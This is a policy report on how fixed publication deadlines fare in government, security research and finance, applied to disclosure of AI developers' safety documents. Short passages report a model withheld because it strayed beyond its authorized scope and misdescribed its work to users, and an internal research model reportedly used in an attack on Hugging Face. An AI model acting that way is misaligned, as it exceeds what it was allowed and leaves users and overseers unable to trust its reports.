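The historians calculate that they must publish eight volumes a year to reach the 30-year target eventually. They published six in 2010. *Secrecy Overwhelms*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the oversight committee's finding that they had made "no progress" towards the deadline that year. They averaged eight volumes a year between 2015 and 2018, but published only two in 2019. In 2025, they published two volumes and three chapters of another.

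### How much of the delay comes from other agencies

The State Department calls declassification "the single greatest factor" that prevents publication by the 30-year deadline, and says reviews often take a decade or more. The department has an interest in blaming other agencies, but the outside committee, mostly scholars representing historical and other professional associations, reached much the same conclusion over many years.

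The Historical Advisory Committee made its most specific criticism in its *Report of the Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation* for 2019. That year, the Defense Department responded to less than a third of the volumes it had received and took more than four times as long as the law allows, which would be at least 16 months for a first review. Only two volumes came out, and the Committee blamed Defense "largely if not exclusively" for this.

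Declassification doesn't explain all of the delay. The minutes of the Committee's December 2024 meeting, *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024*, record a State Department historian saying that he had begun his research for the North Africa volume in 2015. The deadline for documents from 1981 had passed four years before that, so part of the volume would have been late even if every agency had reviewed it instantly.

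The historians' own capacity is limited. According to the Historical Advisory Committee's report for 2021, the office struggled to fill vacancies because the government's job requirements for historians dated from 1962 and excluded the most qualified candidates. Historians also had little access to important presidential records, which were waiting to be moved to a new site. In December 2021, Congress gave the historians access to other agencies' records 20 years after the events, which should leave ten years for research, review and editing.

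The reviewing agencies also have too much work. In many of them, the same staff handle public requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which the Committee says must come first. The State Department says lawsuits over these requests also take up reviewers' time. The historians' volumes also have a legal deadline, but they still fall behind in the queue. An AI developer could face a similar conflict if the same staff have to prepare last year's evaluation results for publication and finish the system card for next week's launch.

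Some of the delay looks more like unwillingness to release documents than a shortage of staff. In 2010, the Committee complained that the CIA resisted declassifying documents that were already public. In 2019, the Defense Department resisted sending a disputed volume to an appeals panel until the president's national security adviser stepped in. The State Department says the Energy Department and parts of the Defense Department have declined to release old information about nuclear weapons even though it meets the government's own criteria for declassification.

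### What public reporting achieved

The Defense Department's case is the best evidence that public criticism can help. The Committee had urged the department to set up a central team for the series, as the State Department and CIA had done. Committee members also worked with congressional staff on a law that required the Secretary of Defense to report on progress, and a senior State Department official raised the matter with his counterpart at Defense.

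The new team took over on 30 July 2020 and inherited 19 volumes containing 1,250 documents. Within seven months it had reviewed 1,022 of them (about 82%), releasing 76% of those in full and the rest in part. It did this during the pandemic, while many other officials were working from home.

Since the department could clear most of the backlog in seven months, the earlier delay probably had more to do with priorities and organization than with a shortage of reviewers. It's hard to say how much the Committee's reports helped, because Congress and senior officials were pressing the department at the same time. But the reports did identify the agency responsible and propose the remedy it later adopted.

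Reporting helped much less with documents about covert operations. The historians need approval from a special panel before they can acknowledge an operation, and the panel largely stopped working in 2016. The Committee repeatedly drew attention to this, but fixing it was up to White House officials. By the end of 2021, the problem was holding up more than a dozen volumes. Real progress came only in 2025, when the National Security Council backed a new process and acknowledged seven operations.

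The government could also dismiss the Committee's members, and President Trump dismissed all nine in April 2025, as The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reported. Four months earlier, a State Department official had told a public meeting that people trusted the series because an outside committee oversaw it. The American Historical Association objected that federal law makes the Committee permanent and that it couldn't carry out its duties without members. PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025) summarizes an official notice cancelling the meetings due in September and December.

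The State Department still sent Congress its own report for 2025, which was frank about the backlog but also called the department's history website "award-winning". The department later added a correction saying that, as far as its historians knew, the site had received no awards. The mistake is trivial, but an independent author would have had less reason to make such a claim.

### Which lessons apply to AI developers?

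Trial sponsors are the closer comparison because, like AI developers, they publish their own documents. Their overall on-time rate of 40.9% is probably too low a forecast for the largest AI companies, which have plenty of staff and money. Among trial sponsors, companies and experienced organizations were on time most often. However, the trials study counted sponsors as experienced if they had registered many trials, while an AI company may launch only a few major models a year. A small developer that reaches the frontier for the first time might do much worse than an established one.

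Enforcement of AI disclosure laws could easily be just as weak. At the 2019 rate, daily fines for a trial reported late would exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation after 83 days, yet many sponsors ignored the deadline while the FDA wasn't collecting fines. The size of the legal penalty alone is therefore weak evidence of whether AI companies will publish on time.

Outside reviewers could help if the organization under review can't easily get rid of them. Under the Illinois audit rule, a company probably couldn't leave the auditor's post empty, as the government did with the Committee, but it could replace its auditor after a critical report.

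The foreign policy series is a poor guide to most AI documents because its publication involves more parties. A single volume may need approval from several agencies, and any one of them can delay it. An AI developer owns most of its records and can decide alone to publish them. The comparison is closer if a document includes confidential material from customers, outside testers or a government agency, and each of them can block publication.

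In 2025, the State Department partly remedied such blockages by starting to publish chapters as soon as the agencies cleared them. Readers got the chapters on Canada, West Germany and the Nordic countries while the other six in that volume were still uncleared. An AI rule could work the same way, so that a dispute over one passage about training methods wouldn't hold back a hundred pages of test results.

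A long lag can also make a deadline harder to meet. After 30 years, the people who wrote the documents have usually retired, and reviewers have to work out what other officials have already released. A developer publishing after three months can still ask the staff who ran the tests. It should also have less left to do than a trial sponsor, which spends much of its year analyzing data, because a developer has normally finished its main safety tests by launch.

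These differences make it hard to use past delays to predict how late a developer would be. If a developer overran a three-month lag by the same 59 days as the median trial, the public would get the documentation after about five months. If overruns instead grow in proportion to the lag, the documentation would be only about two weeks late.

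## Where have fixed publication deadlines in other fields been met?

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for security flaws, has postponed its publication deadline in about one case in 200. The Federal Reserve seems to have released details of its loans to banks on schedule since 2012, and patent offices publish most applications 18 months after filing. But researchers mostly ignored the US National Institutes of Health's request to make their papers free to read until the agency made it a requirement.

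### Project Zero: a deadline of 90 days

When Project Zero finds a flaw, it sends a technical report to the vendor (the company or open-source project that maintains the software). If the vendor hasn't released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero normally publishes the report anyway.

During the wait, normally only the vendor, Project Zero's members and a few Google engineers who work with them part-time can read the report. Project Zero (2019) usually refuses to share reports with other affected organizations, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. If a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero makes the details public, so the vendor can't gain time by disputing the report.

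The Project Zero team adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never arrived. Under the deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster, based on reports about the same product over seven years, and another doubled how often it issued security updates. Project Zero chose these examples itself, so they may not be typical.

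In February 2015 the team added a 14-day grace period, which it grants only if the vendor commits to releasing a patch within that time. One reason was that a vendor's regular monthly update had been due two days after a deadline. The table shows what happened to the flaws from then until 29 July 2025.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor released a patch within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
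| Vendor released a patch in the grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Project Zero published with no patch available | 60 | 3.1% |

Project Zero reports that vendors fixed 96.9% of these flaws "under deadline", but that figure includes fixes made during the grace period. Of the 298 flaws still open after 90 days, vendors fixed about 80% in the following two weeks. A short, fixed extension was therefore long enough for most of the late fixes, though some of those vendors might have finished by day 90 if they had known there was no extension. According to Schoen (2022), vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, but 14% of the 2021 flaws still needed the grace period.

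These figures measure how quickly vendors write patches. A disclosure rule depends more on whether the publisher keeps to its own deadline, and the record on that is better. Google's Project Zero extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 flaws, and those 10 came from five incidents. The longest wait, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two related sets of flaws in computer processors. Project Zero counted the extensions itself, and no outsider is known to have checked whether it published the other reports on time.

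From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors that patched a flaw within 90 days another 30 days of secrecy after the patch, so that users had time to install it. A flaw patched on day 83 became public on day 113, while one the vendor had not patched became public on day 90. The extra delay rewarded vendors for finishing on time, whereas most extensions go to organizations that are running late.

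### A public list of what is due

In July 2025, Project Zero began to announce each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The aim was to warn companies that build on someone else's software. For example, a chip maker may fix a driver months before a phone maker includes the fix in an update.

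The announcements also let outsiders see which reports are due, as the clinical trial registry does for trial results. Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* covers reports the team filed from June to December 2025. As of March 2026, the dates showed that vendors had fixed roughly two-thirds of the flaws within 90 days and nearly nine in ten within 104 days.

For 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* shows 46 reports that had reached the 90-day limit by 3 November. Vendors had resolved 37 of them (about 80%) within the limit and another three by day 101. In both years, the share resolved within 90 days was below the 84.5% for 2015 to 2025, but there are so few reports that a few slow vendors can change a year's share a lot.

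Google was one of the slow vendors. Five of the six reports from 2026 that were overdue and still open concerned Google's Pixel phones or its Android operating system. Two of them had been open for 231 days. Google also took about 200 days to fix each of three flaws from 2025 in BigWave, a video component in Pixel phones.

These cases are a useful test because Google employs the Project Zero team and has an interest in keeping its own flaws undisclosed. The team still listed those flaws as overdue. However, the trackers don't record when Project Zero published the technical details, so they can't show whether it did so as promptly for Google's flaws as for everyone else's.

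### A shorter deadline with fewer exceptions

Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero would publish every report after 90 days, whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the grace period and the 30 days of secrecy after a patch.

AI is the main reason for the change. Language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner, so secrecy protects users for less time. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which makes the 30-day wait after a patch nearly worthless. AI also weakens Project Zero's earlier argument that publishing an unfixed flaw helped attackers little because turning a report into a working attack took substantial further work. Silvanovich accepts that an immediate cut to 30 days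 could have harmed users while vendors were still improving their processes.

Vendors also objected that they may stop trying to meet a deadline if it is impossible. This objection applies to any publication deadline. Project Zero responded by announcing the cuts in advance, so vendors have almost 14 months to prepare for the 30-day limit.

The old exceptions had also become too much work. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a single flaw was fixed. Under the new policy it will still report whether a fix exists, but this no longer affects the publication date. The team wants both sides to be able to automate the process. A few exceptions remain for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws whose details others have made public, vendors who request early publication,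 and rare cases like Spectre.

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes one critic of the policy, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". The same article reports that researchers had found 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Three days after Project Zero's change, Anthropic cut its own 90-day window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It is too early to tell how many vendors will meet the shorter deadlines.

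The change is relevant to AI documentation because it shows that a rule with many exceptions can become unmanageable as the number of cases grows, even if it worked when there were few.

### Patent applications: a deadline of 18 months

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from using an invention, in return for a public description of it. Patent offices in the United States, Europe and most other large economies publish applications about 18 months after filing, often before they decide whether to grant the patent. The office already has the full text, so the applicant does not need to write or send anything when the date arrives.

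The publication period starts on the earliest filing date that the applicant relies on. Suppose an inventor files a provisional US application, a cheaper placeholder, in January 2025 and the full application in January 2026. The patent office would publish the full application around July 2026, six months after receiving it. The inventor could delay publication by giving up the earlier date, but the invention might then no longer count as new.

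US law lets an applicant opt out of publication by asking when it files and certifying that it has not sought and will not seek a patent on the invention in any country that publishes applications after 18 months. If it later applies in such a country, it must tell the US office within 45 days or it can lose the US application. An application under this exception stays private unless the office grants a patent. The exception is of little use to a company that wants protection in several countries.

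If a US defense agency or another authorized agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office issues a secrecy order, regardless of the applicant's wishes. The office can't publish the application or grant the patent while the order lasts. An order runs for up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Several thousand orders are in force, a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of applications the office receives every year.

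There is no known independent audit of whether patent offices publish on time, so there is no compliance rate to compare with Project Zero's. Widespread delays would still be hard to hide, because each published application shows its filing and publication dates. It would be harder for outsiders to notice if an office failed to publish an application at all.

### Federal Reserve loans: a deadline of about two years

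The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its discount window to lend to banks that need cash at short notice. Banks worry that depositors and investors will take such a loan as a sign of trouble. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, therefore allows a delay before the Fed has to name the borrowers.

The Federal Reserve holds the loan records and publishes them in quarterly batches. The law requires the Fed to publish each record by the end of the eighth calendar quarter after the one in which it made the loan. Records of loans made on 1 January and 31 March 2023 were therefore due on 31 March 2025, so the lag ranges from 24 to 27 months. The Federal Reserve's *Quarterly Transaction Data* describes the lag as approximately two years.

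The available dates suggest that the Fed has been punctual. The Federal Reserve (2012) published the first batch, covering loans from 22 July to 30 September 2010, on 28 September 2012, two days before it was due. An old version of the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Lending*, last updated on 30 December 2016, has files for 18 consecutive quarters. The newest file covers the last quarter of 2014 and was due on 31 December 2016.

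Later dates fit the same pattern. In the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Announcements*, notes about loans from June and December 2022 are dated 28 June and 31 December 2024, each the last working day of the quarter when the data were due. A March 2019 note gave June of that year as the release date for loans from the second quarter of 2017, which was also the quarter when they were due. No missed quarter is apparent, though this is not an audit of every release.

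Some of the notes reveal small mistakes by the Fed. For example, it charged six borrowers half a percentage point too much in December 2022, and it told readers how to find those loans in the data. In July 2015 it corrected the amount of a 2012 loan from $200,000 to $100,000. Data published on time can therefore still contain errors, although publication gives others a chance to find them.

Emergency lending programs have a separate publication deadline of one year. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Fed created the Bank Term Funding Program, which made new loans until March 2024 and formally ended in March 2025. *Takeaways from the data release of borrowing from the Fed* (Huther, 2025) reports that the Fed published all 9,812 transactions when the program ended. That was about a year after the last new loans, so the release seems to have been on time or early, whether the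 year is counted from the last new loans or from the program's formal end.

During the same bank failures, the publication delay kept the public from seeing how concentrated the borrowing was. Discount window borrowing hit a record, which observers could have taken as a sign that many banks were in danger. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) found from the data released later that First Republic alone accounted for most of the borrowing. Huther calculates that three failed banks and their successors took more than 80% of the money lent between 13 and 31 March 2023, in 3% of the transactions.

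The public had the Fed's total lending figures in 2023 and waited two years only for the borrowers' names and the loan details. The Fed's experience suggests that an accurate summary, such as a system card, can still mislead readers.

### NIH-funded papers: a deadline of 12 months

NIH wanted people without journal subscriptions to be able to read the medical research it funded. It asked researchers to deposit their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, a free online archive. The archive could keep a manuscript closed for up to 12 months after publication, which protected the journal's subscription income, and then opened it to everyone.

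The archive held each paper and released it, but the weak point was that somebody had to deposit the paper first. The policy began as a voluntary request in May 2005, and early the next year NIH reported that researchers had deposited fewer than 4% of eligible papers.

Congress required NIH-funded researchers to deposit their papers in PubMed Central starting in April 2008. Compliance rose to roughly 75% by 2012. In July 2013, NIH began holding back continuing grant payments if papers from the grant didn't comply, and compliance rose to a little over 80% within about a year.

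Most of the increase therefore came before NIH withheld any money. The legal requirement probably caused much of it, but journals also deposited many papers on their authors' behalf, and researchers may have expected penalties to follow. The figures also don't show how late papers were, so a paper that reached the archive well after its due date could still raise the rate.

NIH ended the 12-month delay for papers that journals accept on or after 1 July 2025. These papers must be free to read as soon as the journal publishes them. The agency had originally planned to make the change at the end of December 2025.

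### Why did these deadlines hold?

One possible explanation is that deadlines are met when the publisher gains nothing from delay, or when an organization that fails to comply loses something valuable. The table shows whether each condition holds in the four cases.

| Case | Trigger | Permitted lag | Who holds the document | Who publishes | Does the publisher gain from delay? | What can be lost? |
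|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days | Project Zero and the vendor | Project Zero | No, except perhaps for flaws in Google's products | Nothing for the publisher |
| Patent applications | Earliest filing date | 18 months | Patent office | Patent office | No | An inventor who doesn't file gets no patent |
| Federal Reserve loans | Quarter of the loan | About two years | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | Probably, at least at first | No specific penalty |
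| NIH-funded papers, before July 2025 | Journal publication | Up to 12 months | PubMed Central, after deposit | PubMed Central | No, though some journals did | Grant payments, from 2013 |

Project Zero best supports the idea that the publisher's interests matter. When vendors chose the publication date for similar reports, many fixes took more than six months. After Project Zero, which had no product at stake, began choosing the date, reports came out on a schedule and most fixes arrived sooner. Vendors were also improving their security for other reasons during those years, so the deadline may not fully explain the faster fixes.

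Patents satisfy both conditions, so it is impossible to tell from them which one matters. The patent office has no reason to delay publication, and inventors provide a full description because they want the patent. Inventors who value secrecy more can choose not to apply, so the offices' routine publication is not evidence about inventions that people kept secret.

The Federal Reserve is a counter-example. It was a reluctant publisher, and it loses nothing specific if a batch is late. HousingWire's *federal reserve warns discount window becoming too transparent* reports that in 2011 the Fed released documents on crisis loans because of freedom of information requests from Bloomberg and Fox News. Yet it appears to have met the later deadlines. The two-year lag probably helped, since most discount window loans last only a day or so, and news of a loan is far less damaging long after the bank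 has repaid it. A long delay can therefore weaken a publisher's motive for breaking the rule, provided the information becomes less sensitive in that time.

Having no motive to delay publication doesn't help much if nobody makes time for the work. Under the voluntary NIH policy, most researchers had little to gain from keeping a paper behind a subscription, but they still didn't deposit it, because that took time and brought them no immediate benefit. Federal agencies were also often late in reporting clinical trial results.

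A better explanation may be that deadlines hold when the publisher already has the finished document and can release it without anyone else's agreement. This fits patents as well as Project Zero, which writes its own reports, and the Fed, which only has to export records it already keeps. At NIH, almost all the difficulty came before the archive had the manuscript. The State Department's historians, by contrast, needed permission from several agencies, and trial sponsors still had to analyze and write up their results after the time limit had begun to run.

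This explanation comes from the same four cases, so they can't also prove it. They were chosen because they are well-known examples of delayed publication, so the list would probably miss a deadline that an obscure agency quietly stopped meeting. Project Zero and NIH produced their own compliance figures. The documents are also fairly standard, and a table of loans may be easier to publish on time than a long report.

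Exceptions also make the records look better. The patent office doesn't miss a deadline when it withholds an invention under a secrecy order, even though such inventions are among the hardest to publish. Project Zero counts a patch released on day 100 as meeting the deadline if it granted the grace period. A compliance rate for AI documents could be inflated in the same way if developers could exclude the most sensitive material.

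AI developers lack most of the advantages in these cases. Under a simple delayed-disclosure rule, the developer would hold the only full copy, decide what to redact, and be responsible for publishing it, and it would often gain from waiting. Someone would also have to prepare the test records for outside readers. The Model Reports that the EU's AI Office already receives are closer to patent applications, but someone would still have to decide what to redact before publication. Disputes over redactions could lead to the kind of case-by-case negotiation that Project Zero has just abandoned.

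## Why would a fixed delay grow in practice?

A fixed delay can grow because a developer has more documents than its reviewers can clear, or because it gains from publishing late. The developer can also lengthen the delay without breaking the rule by arranging its releases so that the deadline comes later or never comes.

### More documents than reviewers can clear

Before a developer publishes its full records on a model, someone has to check them for trade secrets, security risks and mistakes. Suppose six documents a month fall due for this check but the reviewers can clear only five. The backlog grows by one document a month, so twelve are waiting after a year. A new document then waits 2.4 months for the reviewers to clear them.

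If the rule allows three months from the trigger and the review starts straight away, outsiders won't notice the shortage of reviewers until the wait reaches three months. That happens when 15 documents are in the queue, which takes 15 months. After that every document is late, and each further month adds about six days to the wait. With a permitted lag of 12 months, the same shortage would stay hidden for five years. A long lag gives a company more time to fix the shortage, but it also gives the company less reason to notice it.

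Catching up is also slow. If the company hires more reviewers after the first year and they can clear seven documents a month, the queue shrinks by only one document a month and takes another year to empty.

Documents can be late even when the reviewers keep up on average. In a simple model of a queue, documents arrive at random, take a random time to review, and go through one team in order. The average time from arrival to completion is:

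T = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

The table gives the results for a team that can clear five documents a month.

| Documents arriving each month | Average time to completion | Share taking more than three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 months | Less than 1% |
| 4 | 1 month | 5% |
| 4.5 | 2 months | 22% |
| 4.8 | 5 months | 55% |

A 20% increase in arrivals, from 4 to 4.8, makes the average time five times as long, raising it to five months, although the team still has a little spare capacity. These are long-run averages, and a team that started with an empty queue would take years to reach them. However, clustered launches would produce longer waits than random arrivals do.

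The model also assumes that reviewers take documents in order, which is unlikely if the same people handle launches. If launch-day system cards use four of the team's five slots a month, one slot is left for everything due later. The State Department's historians had a similar problem when their volumes had to wait behind public records requests.

### How long one public report took

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a useful real case because it covered AI models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and much of the evidence was confidential. It assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to an announcement of the report dated 19 May, 64 days after that period ended and 92 days after it began.

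Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version and sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date. The companies could not veto the report, as some could under earlier agreements with METR, but their comments led to minor corrections and additions.

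On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member described how the report was produced. METR sent the companies a questionnaire, and its contacts there passed the answers up to more senior people. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received an official response. Because the companies could still redact what they had shared, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence for months. The wider discussion that might have improved the report began only near the end, after the group had cleared the redactions and could talk to more people, and it raised many new considerations.

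The staff member uses this experience to argue for total research transparency, the AI Futures Project's proposal, and so has a reason to emphasize the difficulties. Neither account gives the length of each step, so we can't tell how much of the 64 days went to company approvals and how much to METR's own testing and writing. METR had no legal deadline, and this was a pilot without an established template, so a second report might be quicker. A developer that needed 64 days to write and clear one document would meet a 90-day deadline. If the same staff had to handle two such documents with the same deadline, one after the other, the second would be 38 days late.

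Needing approval from four companies also makes a delay more likely. If each company independently had an 80% chance of finishing within a month, the chance that all four would finish in that time would be only 41%. A developer publishing its own records needs fewer approvals, though customers and outside testers may need to agree to parts of the document.

METR let companies leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. A company that was running late or disliked METR's findings could have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. No company is known to have done this. If a disclosure scheme offered the same option, its record would include only the documents that companies had been willing to finish.

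Companies could also redact or anonymize any confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned this publicly only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. A reader commenting below the report's summary argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Such an evaluator would also find it hard to hurry a slow company.

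Some documents need more than one review, which takes up more of reviewers' time. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its assessment of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in an original and an updated version, because it expected Anthropic to revise the section. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a copy that included five passages missing from the public version. If one document in five comes back once, four new documents a month require 4.8 reviews, enough to raise the long-run average in the table from one month to five.

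Outside testers also have limited capacity. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long they had with each model before launch. An AI model did most of the research for the list, so individual entries need checking. According to the list, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while the EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, another tester, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

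A later deadline could give testers weeks they don't get before a launch. But a few organizations test models for several companies, so a busy month at one developer could delay another's documents.

### Gaining time without missing the deadline

A company that wants more time can often get it by choosing how to label, divide or describe its models. The examples below are mostly possible abuses rather than known ones.

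If the delay starts at "general availability", a company can put off the deadline by calling its product a preview. Google's plan to publish a full report once Gemini 2.5 became generally available had this effect, whether or not Google intended it. The American state laws already cover previews, but a company might use their exception for development and evaluation by describing its first customers as evaluators.

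Frequent updates can also postpone a deadline. If documentation is due 90 days after the latest version of a model, and the company releases a new version every 60 days, the documentation never falls due. Giving each version its own due date would solve this, but reviewers would have more documents to read.

A company can also divide one large improvement into several small ones. If an update needs new documentation only when it scores at least 10% higher than the previous version on a chosen benchmark, five updates of 8% each would raise the score by 47% without requiring any. If the rule instead compared each update with the last documented version, the second update would score about 17% higher and would need a new document.

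Documenting related models together saves companies work and spares readers repetition. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. But if a company alone decides which models are closely related, it can use the same approach to avoid a full report on a model that deserves one.

A company could also publish a weaker document on time and keep the fuller one private. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 in addition to its own Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the compliance framework is weaker and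 has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic has published both frameworks, but a company that wrote two versions of its test results and published only the one written for the law would still appear to disclose on time.

Redactions can delay publication if the company and the regulator have to settle them first. Suppose a company has good reason to remove ten passages but removes 60, and the regulator can examine ten a month. The examination then takes six months instead of one. The company risks little, because at worst it has to restore text it had no right to remove. It can also offer to drop some of the 50 weak redactions in return for keeping one that hides an embarrassing result.

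Publishing the undisputed text on the due date would prevent most of this delay. The State Department began doing this with cleared chapters in 2025. The missing passages could still be the most important ones, as they were in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

### Holding back bad news

A company is most likely to want a delay when the document contains bad news. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, studied this in listed companies by comparing how far share prices moved after good and bad news was announced to investors. If managers let good news out early but save up bad news until there is too much to hide, prices will fall further on bad news than they rise on good news, because investors already know much of the good news by the time it is announced and are more surprised by the bad.

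The announcements included dividend changes and managers' revisions to their own forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of the study. Kothari and colleagues found that prices did move more on bad news than on good news and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. The study supports the existence of a delay but doesn't give its length, because the size of a price fall can't show how many days managers waited. Prices could also move more on bad news because the news itself is more significant. A company might cut its dividend only when it is in serious trouble but raise it after a modest improvement. The cut would then be bigger news even if managers announced both without delay.

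Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, note that earlier studies reached conflicting results and that researchers can't observe what managers privately know. As an indirect sign of hidden bad news, they used unusually high short selling (bets that a share price will fall) that other factors didn't explain. They found that managers generally withhold bad news, less so in companies at higher risk of lawsuits and more so where managers had more reason to support the share price.

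WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so both influences now apply to it. Its managers have a share price to protect, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. It's unclear how much this will affect safety documents. Investors care a great deal about dividends and profit forecasts, but they may largely ignore a poor result on a test for deceptive behavior unless it threatens a launch.

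Managers may also choose when to disclose. Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) describes research showing that executives report good news quickly but hold bad news until the media are full of bad economic news. An AI developer with a three-month lag could likewise wait for a scandal at a rival, or for its own next product launch, and still publish on time.

If companies do this, readers can treat a missing document as a sign of bad news. Suppose half of a company's documents contain bad news. The company publishes 80% of the favorable ones within 30 days and holds all the unfavorable ones until the deadline. A document that is still missing after 30 days then has an 83% chance of being unfavorable. But if a backlog means that only 30% of the favorable documents come out within 30 days, the chance falls to 59%. A company with something to hide may therefore benefit from a general backlog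 and have less reason to hire people to clear it.

### When the trigger never arrives

A deadline that starts at public release has no effect while a company keeps a model internal. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

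During those weeks, Anthropic had no duty to publish a transparency report on Mythos and had not officially announced it. Anthropic's February risk report was no substitute, because the section that METR reviewed argued that the risk was low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Mythos was more capable. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that Anthropic later gave Mythos only to approved organizations. SB 53 would have required a transparency report at that point, unless the evaluation exception applied.

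The date of a three-month deadline would have depended heavily on the trigger. Internal use began on 24 February, so the documentation would have been due on 24 May if counted from then. Counted from the announcement, it would have been due no earlier than 7 July. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, cites a post in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June. Counted from the end of that period, the documentation would have been due in September.

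OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra might never have reached a release trigger. In late September 2026, the company announced that it would not release the model. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on how it told users about its work. OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

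No system card for GPT-6.1 Astra is known. OpenAI describes the subject of its system card website as "deployed AI systems", and it did not deploy this model to the public. The company published the addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November, 50 days after announcing its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The GPT-6.2 card's section on internal deployment concerns the GPT-6.2 models.

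A release trigger therefore leaves out some of the models with the most worrying test results. Suppose a company finishes ten models and withholds the two that did worst in safety tests. The public receives eight fairly reassuring documents and may conclude that the company's models are safer than they are. Except where a certificate of delay is in force, the clinical trials law avoids this problem because its deadline applies even if the drug never goes on sale.

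Some models are never meant for release. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, reports that one of OpenAI's internal research models played the main part in July's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had not intended to release it. A rule based on public release would never have required documents about that model, which the public heard about because of the attack.

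OpenAI probably has internal documents that it could publish. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model can move to the next. A disclosure rule could start the clock when a model passes the review for internal deployment, or when it fails the review for release. The company would still run the reviews, but it should have a dated record of each decision.

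Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 is harder to interpret because it covered several delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, links the six weeks to the release of a model. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI links them to the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the pretraining delay from a pause in the general release of new models.

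The postponed training hardly affects disclosure, because there is no finished model to document, but the release pause matters more. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused some launches until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Amodei doesn't name the models in the passage that Johnson quotes. If documents are due only after release, outsiders therefore can't work out which ones the pause has delayed, or check whether any exist.

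Even if the delay started at first internal use, people could still disagree about the date. A company that limits a model to a small group of testers could claim that internal deployment hasn't started. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, but Tech Trenches reports that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The delay could start on the first day, when safety researchers begin to use the model, or two weeks later.

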